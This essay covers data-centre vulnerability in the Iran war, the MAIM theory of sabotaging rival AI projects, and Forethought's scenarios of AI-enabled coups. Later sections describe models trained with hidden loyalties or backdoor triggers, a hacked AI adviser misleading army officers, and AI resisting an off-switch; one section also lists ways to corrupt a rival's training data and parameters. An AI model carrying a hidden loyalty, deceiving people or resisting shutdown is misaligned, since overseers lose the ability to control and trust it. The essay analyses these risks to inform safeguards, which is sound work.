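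Iran's Fars News Agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and aimed to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military runs Claude and other software on Amazon's cloud, but perhaps not on these machines. In an article republished by Georgia Tech, a doctoral student there notes that American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission. The student suspects that Iran wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to Washington and unsettle the world economy, or simply hit what it could. Other targets included airports and hotels.

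Amazon would not comment on the Iranian claim, and nobody has shown that the strikes interrupted any military computing. The American bombing campaign continued for another five weeks, so any effect on it was probably small.

Both sides continued to attack data centres. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre belonging to Iran's Bank Sepah on 11 March. On 31 March Iran threatened a list of American technology companies. The *Financial Times* reported a drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle site in Dubai on 2 April.

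Iran also threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. Clancy and Naugle write that Iran's threats came to nothing. That seems true of Stargate, but if the reports from early April are correct, it is not true of the wider threat.

### What it costs to stop a data centre

An Iranian Shahed drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, so Stargate costs at least 600,000 times as much as one drone. That ratio overstates the attacker's advantage, because a Shahed's warhead could wreck part of a building but not a whole campus, and most drones don't arrive. In Russia's raid on Ukraine of 5 February, about 7% of the drones hit something. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 100 hits would have to launch about 1,500 drones, which would cost up to $75 million, still only 0.25% of Stargate's price.

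The attacker can also disable a data centre without destroying its chips. Cooling units and generators sit outside the main halls, and Winter-Levy told the *Financial Times* that knocking out some of the chillers could take a whole site offline. If a $30 billion site loses its value evenly over four years, each idle month wastes about $600 million.

These sums leave out retaliation. Iran was already at war with the United States when it hit Amazon. A state at peace would have to weigh the benefit of damaging a data centre against the risk of war.

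### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think this vulnerability could keep the peace. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals have reason to stop it, because it might succeed or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Each state therefore expects its rivals to sabotage such a project and has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is already the default situation between the great powers.

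Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. A state would begin by spying, for example by breaking into a developer's phones or workplace messages. It could then use hackers or insiders to corrupt training data, model parameters or the software that handles faulty chips. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim might never detect the sabotage. The state could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missiles, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect missiles would probably be unnecessary.

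Threats of milder action, such as covert sabotage, are easier to believe than threats of missile strikes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state counts its rival's dominance as a loss of 1,000 and a war as a loss of 5,000, and thinks the rival's project has a 30% chance of success. Missile strikes would cut that chance to 10%, reducing the expected loss from the rival's dominance by 200, but a 20% risk of war would add an expected loss of 1,000. Covert sabotage would cut the chance only to 25%, reducing the expected loss by 50, but if it carries a 0.5% risk of war, it adds only 25. The state would therefore choose sabotage. Its rival, knowing this, might accept a few setbacks and carry on.

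Critics have disputed each step of this reasoning. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state may not be able to tell how far its rival's AI has advanced. It could count chips and still miss a breakthrough in method, or it could mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack without cause.

Choosing when to act is just as difficult. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI worries that AI systems that begin to improve themselves could advance faster than governments can decide what to do. States would then have to act early, when the evidence is weakest. Acting late may achieve nothing, because the owner of a finished model can copy it to other sites within hours.

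Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. A developer can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy, and a state that expects attacks can spread its chips over more sites. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), three RAND researchers doubted the parallel with nuclear deterrence and warned of escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an unmistakable act, whereas a state that sabotaged a rival's AI project would be striking first, in response to gradual progress.

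Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this. They want rival governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could examine a project and report only whether it broke the rules, so that states don't have to rely on spies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the critics that deterrence can work without perfect information or perfectly clear limits, as it did in the Cold War, and that the alternatives are worse.

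The reply makes a fair point about clear limits, but it doesn't solve the problem of reassurance. Deterrence works only if a state that holds back can expect its rivals to leave it alone. Because the same data centre can serve customers one week and train a dangerous model the next, a state can't easily prove its restraint until inspections exist, and it may be sabotaged whatever it does. The Iranian strikes confirm that data centres are easy to damage. They provide little evidence about whether the threat of damage would make a great power abandon an AI project, since Iran was not trying to stop one.

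### Protecting the stock or spreading it out

A state could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. The delay may matter more than the money, because a stock of computing power that isn't growing soon shrinks as a share of the world's total, and underground sites are very hard to enlarge. Burial also doesn't protect against hackers or disloyal staff.

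Air defence is quicker to arrange. Ukraine used a Patriot in 2023 to shoot down a Kinzhal, a missile Russia describes as hypersonic, so Hendrycks and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. But Patriot interceptors are expensive and were running short in 2026, and a battery that guards a data centre can't also guard an air base. Cheap interceptors and walls around the cooling units would be a better use of money against drones.

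Spare capacity limited the harm in the Gulf. Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three zones, far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all, and it can usually shift work away from a damaged building. But Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing several data centres in the same zone could leave too little capacity to handle the work.

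The more sites a state spreads its chips across, the smaller the share it has to keep in reserve to survive the loss of any one site. That share falls from half its chips with two equal sites to one chip in 11 with 11 equal sites.

Most American data centres are too far away for Iranian drones to reach, but distance gives less protection against an enemy who can smuggle drones in. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them close to air bases deep inside Russia and used them to damage bombers. People who use distant data centres also depend on cables. According to Kahn, 17 submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

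Spreading chips across many sites works best as a defence against missiles. Suppose an attacker has ten missiles, each with an 80% chance of disabling one site. A state with ten equal sites would lose 80% of its computing power on average. If it split the same computing power equally among 1,000 sites, it would lose less than 1% on average. But dispersal doesn't help against a software flaw that every site shares, and it requires more land, power connections and guards.

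How much efficiency a state loses by dispersing its chips depends on what they do. In training, thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results, so developers prefer to put them together. Epoch AI has argued that a developer could spread a very large training run over many distant sites, but would need fast links between them. Inference is much easier to disperse, because each copy of a model can run on a few chips without contacting the other copies.

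A machine workforce is a harder target than the site that trains its successor. By the more cautious estimate, the Pentagon needed about 1,500 chips on its busiest day of the Iran war. A standard cabinet holds 32, according to Clancy and Naugle, so the chips would fill about 47 cabinets, which the Pentagon could divide among several bases. An enemy would struggle to find and destroy them all, but could much more easily find a training site that uses as much electricity as a city.

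Concentrating computing power in a few huge data centres is dangerous in a crisis. If two rivals each depend on a few such sites, whichever strikes first can cripple the other's AI projects, and each has to worry that the other will do so. Spreading the chips across more sites reduces the temptation to strike first, but companies own most of the chips, and a company in a commercial race has little reason to pay for dispersal.

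States can't disperse chip manufacturing nearly as quickly. Most of the advanced factories are still in Taiwan, within range of thousands of Chinese missiles and rockets. If those factories were lost, existing chips would keep working, so the American lead would survive at first, but neither side could easily replace any chips it lost after that.

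## Rule by force without willing soldiers

Almost any army can outgun an unarmed crowd, but a ruler needs soldiers who will fire on their own people, and in a crisis there may be too few at any wage. Machine soldiers would then add force that the ruler could not have hired, so the claim that computing power gives a coercive advantage could hold more strongly at home than abroad.

### Why rulers fear the people they arm

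Police and secret police do most of a dictator's daily repression. Svolik (2012) points out in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that they lack the numbers, equipment and training to stop an uprising of several tens of thousands of people. The army is therefore the last resort. But the weapons and privileges that let soldiers defeat the opposition also let them overthrow the dictator. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that the military was involved in almost half of all changes of leader in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008.

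Some dictators keep the army weak and hope never to need it. Tunisia's presidents kept theirs small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, President Ben Ali ordered the army to help, its chief of staff refused, and Ben Ali fled. Other rulers face so much unrest that the army can demand what it likes. In Cuba in 1936, the president vetoed a bill that gave the army a bigger role in rural education. The army's chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach the president, and Congress did so because it expected a coup if it refused.

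Between these extremes, ruler and army each test how far the other will go, and sometimes misjudge. In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) uses a game-theoretic model to predict that armies intervene in politics most often where the threat from the public is moderate, and his data from many countries support this.

Dictators have tried to get round the problem by arming people who would fall with them. Saddam Hussein filled Iraq's security services with men from his home area of Tikrit, and the Assads favoured their fellow Alawites in Syria. In 2011, 1,200 Saudi soldiers helped to save Bahrain's monarchy. A stronger secret police has the same drawback as a stronger army, because its officers can use their position for political influence or corruption. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models both dangers.

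Even if machine soldiers had no ambitions of their own, somebody would have to train, repair and update them, and the ruler would have reason to fear those people instead of the soldiers.

### The night the army would not shoot

In the summer of 2024, the UN human rights office, OHCHR, found, Bangladesh's police and paramilitary forces failed to suppress protests against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, even though they shot unarmed people at point-blank range. On 20 July the government imposed a curfew and sent in the army. Some soldiers fired on protesters who posed no imminent threat. Others grew reluctant, and at a large meeting on 3 August junior officers told the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, that they did not want to shoot.

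*Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) cites two serving officers who said that the general met his commanders the next night and decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Hasina left for India by helicopter on 5 August.

That headline simplifies what happened. Prothom Alo's *How Hasina government planned to thwart 'March to Dhaka' on 5 August* quotes a UN finding that late on 4 August the army chief and other officials assured Hasina they could hold the capital. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, says the army chief told her office only on the afternoon of 5 August that the army could not keep protesters from her residence. He may have changed his mind or misled her, and the army had reason to stress its refusal afterwards. But the accounts agree that Hasina could not count on her soldiers by the time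 the crowd arrived.

Hasina had soldiers and weapons, but higher pay was unlikely to produce willing marksmen overnight. If working armed robots had existed, a few thousand of them might have held the roads to her residence.

### Why officers join coups

Soldiers who won't defend a ruler may stay in barracks, but they have to act together to remove him. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for 300 hours. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what he expects the others to do. He rejects the views that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election.

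Suppose, using invented figures, that an officer counts joining a successful coup as a gain of 2 and joining a failed one as a loss of 10. Staying loyal is a gain of 1 if the coup fails and a loss of 5 if it succeeds. He does better to join if he thinks the coup has more than a 61% chance of success. If he likes the president enough that joining carries a further loss of 1, the threshold rises only to 67%. A radio broadcast that raises his estimate of the coup's chances from 40% to 80% would lead him to join in either case.

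This is why plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations, and why Singh advises them to announce that they have already won rather than air their grievances. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin. But according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), his side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters had little support. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off the attack on parliament.

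Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers were leaning towards supporting a revolt by junior officers until the emperor, whom the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a television station, as Singh would have recommended, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases still fit a looser version of the theory, since an emperor's order or a crowd also changes what officers expect of one another. A ruler's record can change those expectations too. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers who have seen a regime survive one coup may never attempt another, however unhappy they become.

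Machines that follow commands do so regardless of what other units might do. If every robot in an army takes orders only from the president, a colonel can't win half of them over with a broadcast. That makes a coup from below harder, although anyone who stole the president's command codes would control the whole army. The president could also carry out a coup from above more easily, because dissolving parliament would no longer require the colonel's agreement.

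### From loyal machines to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out three ways AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. All three are forecasts that assume AI surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Two also assume that governments and armies have deployed it. Of these skills, hacking seems to have advanced the most since the paper was published.

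The first danger is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution, meaning that developers have trained it to put that person's instructions first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. Each of these steps could look reasonable at the time. Later the head of state gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out.

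The second danger is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could replace his researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions, and tell them to make the next model serve him secretly. That model could then help train its successors to do the same. Years later, the army might buy robots that run on one of those successors, and its inspectors might fail to detect the hidden loyalty.

There is some evidence that hidden behaviour of this sort is possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers worked openly and chose a crude trigger. Forethought says it would be very difficult today to give a leading model a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing, but expects this to become easier once machines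 do most of the research.

The third danger is exclusive access. A company or government might keep its most powerful models to itself, and a few people at the top might demand unrestricted use of them. Those few could then use the models as a huge staff of expert advisers, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone else had older models or none.

Forethought says an AI company could probably afford to run "millions or billions" of copies by 2030 if each were as efficient as a human brain. Millions is easier to believe than billions. By the earlier estimate, the world's chips at the end of 2025 could support 2 million to 25 million machine workers. If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 120 times as large by the end of 2030. Unless models had become much more efficient, a company with a fifth of that stock could run roughly 50 million to 600 million workers, which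 is more than any government employs.

### Which steps need a large stock of chips

Forethought does not rank the routes to a coup by the computing power they need, but its scenarios allow a rough judgement.

| Route to power | What the plotter has to control | What more chips would add |
|---|---|---|
| Robot soldiers that put one leader first | The rules developers train into them, and the chain of command | Little, because robots could carry much of their own computing |
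| Robot soldiers with a hidden loyalty | The training of the model, and the records of it | A technical lead that makes tampering harder for others to find |
| Hacking the army's machines | A better hacking model than the defenders have | Wider searches for flaws |
| Secretly building an armed force | Factories, materials and robots | Faster design, but no materials |
| Winning elections unfairly and prosecuting opponents | Public offices and data | More advice, propaganda and surveillance |

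Surveillance is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose each of Bangladesh's 170 million people writes 3,000 tokens of messages a day. On the same assumptions as before, about 4,000 H100s, costing $120 million, could read all of it. At a tenth of the efficiency, it would take 40,000 chips. Many governments could afford that. A state with a hundred times as many chips could analyse each message at greater length, but it couldn't read more messages than people write. Any state would also need access to the messages, which encryption can prevent.

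Surveillance is also of limited use to a government without people willing to act on what it finds. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees to watch 16 million people, but when some 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces let them pass. Machine informers would not have supplied men willing to stop the marchers, even if they had gathered more information about them.

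### What a company without an army could do

A company can try to get what it wants from a state by using influence, refusing service, or using armed force. Influence means persuading officials or helping to elect friendly ones, who can still say no. AI investors and executives committed more than $100 million to a network of American political committees in 2025. A large stock of chips brings in money for such campaigns and could also supply advice and propaganda, but railways and oil companies bought influence long before chips existed.

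Refusing service is closer to coercion, because the company can hurt the state by withholding it. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to switch on Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian warships. Ukraine had no comparable service to turn to, whereas the Pentagon could replace Anthropic. Even a company with no competitors would take a risk by threatening to shut down a country's hospitals or banks, because the threat would give the government a strong reason to take the company over.

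A company with an army can govern millions of people. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and ruled much of India. But it depended on its soldiers' obedience as much as any king did. In 1857 a large part of its Bengal army mutinied, and the next year the British Parliament ended its rule.

Forethought describes a scenario in which a company could use force without relying on obedient people. The company's AI automates research, then other office work, then physical work. The company earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones, which attack military leaders and officials. Forethought argues that such a build-up could stay secret because there would be no human workers to report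 it.

Secrecy would be hard to keep, though. Factories need land, materials and power lines, and satellites can photograph them. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example need as much power as a small town, and until the drones exist, the state can cut off the electricity and arrest the directors. The plan works only if the government hesitates until the company is stronger than the army. Nothing like it has happened, and it requires robots that can run whole factories without people.

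A company might do better to change what officers believe. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers take advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack the system and use it to tell all these officers at once that the army supports the coup. On Singh's theory, that could be enough, without any drones. The plan would fail if officers rang one another to check, or if the president appeared on television, as Erdoğan did.

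### Whether states would still need people

In December 2024, Rudolf Laine argued from his comparison of Blue Origin with SpaceX that AI able to replace labour would make capital (factories and data centres as well as money) matter more and people matter less. Since the industrial revolution, states have had selfish reasons to educate their people and keep them fairly content, because they needed skilled workers, customers and soldiers. People could also strike, and soldiers could threaten a coup. If machines do the work and the fighting, a state loses nothing by neglecting its people, whereas even a feudal lord needed his peasants alive.

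History fits this only in part. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had needed both. But rich democracies also spend heavily on pensions for people who no longer work and could not hurt anyone by striking. Pensioners can vote, and Laine agrees that democracy is people's best protection. A vote counts, however, only while somebody will enforce the result against a president who ignores it. That has always required soldiers and police, so Laine's forecast is most worrying if machines replace them too.

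The usual economic reply to the idea that chip owners will end up with everything is that value moves to whatever remains scarce. If anyone can run a thousand machine engineers, engineers become cheap, and the profits go to owners of things like electricity, copper and land. This is a good reply, and it fits the war with Iran, where missiles ran out before computing did. It is less comforting about people, because a copper mine that no longer needs miners can be very valuable without giving anyone but its owner any power.

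People keep their leverage only if some human work stays scarce. That may well happen, for instance in repairing robots or deciding whom to trust. If 500 technicians kept a robot army running, they could stop it, and the ruler would have to treat them as carefully as dictators now treat generals. But only the technicians would have this leverage, and everyone else would depend on them to use it well.

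### How long an early lead in wealth might last

Laine worries that machine labour would fix today's inequalities in place. Ten years earlier, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had given a reason to expect this in his *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world. Christiano thinks this is mainly because people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation or decide what it will value. Owners also die, governments tax them, and most income goes to wages.

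Capital earns roughly 30% of the world's income, so someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives about 0.3% of that income. If he saves the same fraction of income as everyone else, he pays for 0.3% of the new capital, and his share falls by more than a third each time the world's capital doubles. If machines did all the work, capital would earn all the income, so he would receive 1% of it and keep a 1% share indefinitely. Machine managers could continue to pursue his aims after his death.

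Christiano calls this plausible but very far from certain. The weakest point is the risk of confiscation. He suggests that machines might win political representation. Someone whose values guided 1% of the machines would then also have about 1% of the political influence, and redistribution would not necessarily reduce that person's share. That development would be rather surprising, and without it a government could still tax the fortune away. Early wealth, especially in chips, would last only if its owners kept investing and somebody with weapons protected their property.

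### Keeping machine forces out of a plotter's hands

The strongest reason for doubting an early machine coup is that armies still depend on human soldiers, even in Ukraine, where drones are widely used. Forethought replies that plotters need not replace the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could stop the others from intervening. If a president needed 10,000 armed men to hold the capital and only 4,000 were willing, 6,000 machines could make up the difference, assuming each did the work of one soldier. The machines might also persuade wavering officers that he was going to win.

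States can check the power of companies by seizing their data centres. But this gives no protection against a president, because a government that took over the leading AI companies would put their best models and most of their chips under one authority. Forethought therefore advises against a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and wants legislators and courts to oversee any such project that goes ahead.

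Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and current models already refuse some orders. This is harder in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a parliament each claim that the law is on their side. If the systems defer to whoever wrote their rules, that person gains enormous power. If they defer to a court, the judges could stage the coup. If they interpret the law themselves, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Forethought proposes testing them beforehand on as many unusual cases as possible. Armies may also be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse orders, and Claude's refusals have already counted against Anthropic in court.

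Buyers would have trouble checking what a developer had done. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutron emissions to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. No comparable test exists for AI. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

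Buying robots from several suppliers helps protect against hidden loyalties if each supplier's robots will stop the others' from rebelling. Suppose each supplier's robots have an independent 10% chance of carrying a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, the chance of losing the whole force is 10%. With five equal suppliers, the chance of losing most of the force is under 1%. But the chance that at least one supplier's robots are disloyal rises to 41%, and one disloyal group may be enough if the other four stand idle. If all five suppliers used the same company's AI to design their robots, the failures would not be independent and the gain could disappear.

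Forethought also proposes splitting the command of machine forces among many officers, or requiring several of them to approve a large operation. If each of five officers had an independent 50% chance of refusing an illegal order, all five would approve it only about 3% of the time. Singh's work suggests that their decisions would not be independent, because each officer would be watching the others. A plotter might get all five approvals by convincing each officer that the others had already agreed, though secret votes would make this harder.

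Forethought also suggests two simpler measures. One is a rule that autonomous weapons may never fire on their own country's citizens, so only human soldiers, who can refuse, could be ordered to put down an uprising. The other is an off-switch that works even if the AI has been trained to resist it. Generals would have a defensible reason to oppose the switch, because an enemy who found it could use it too.
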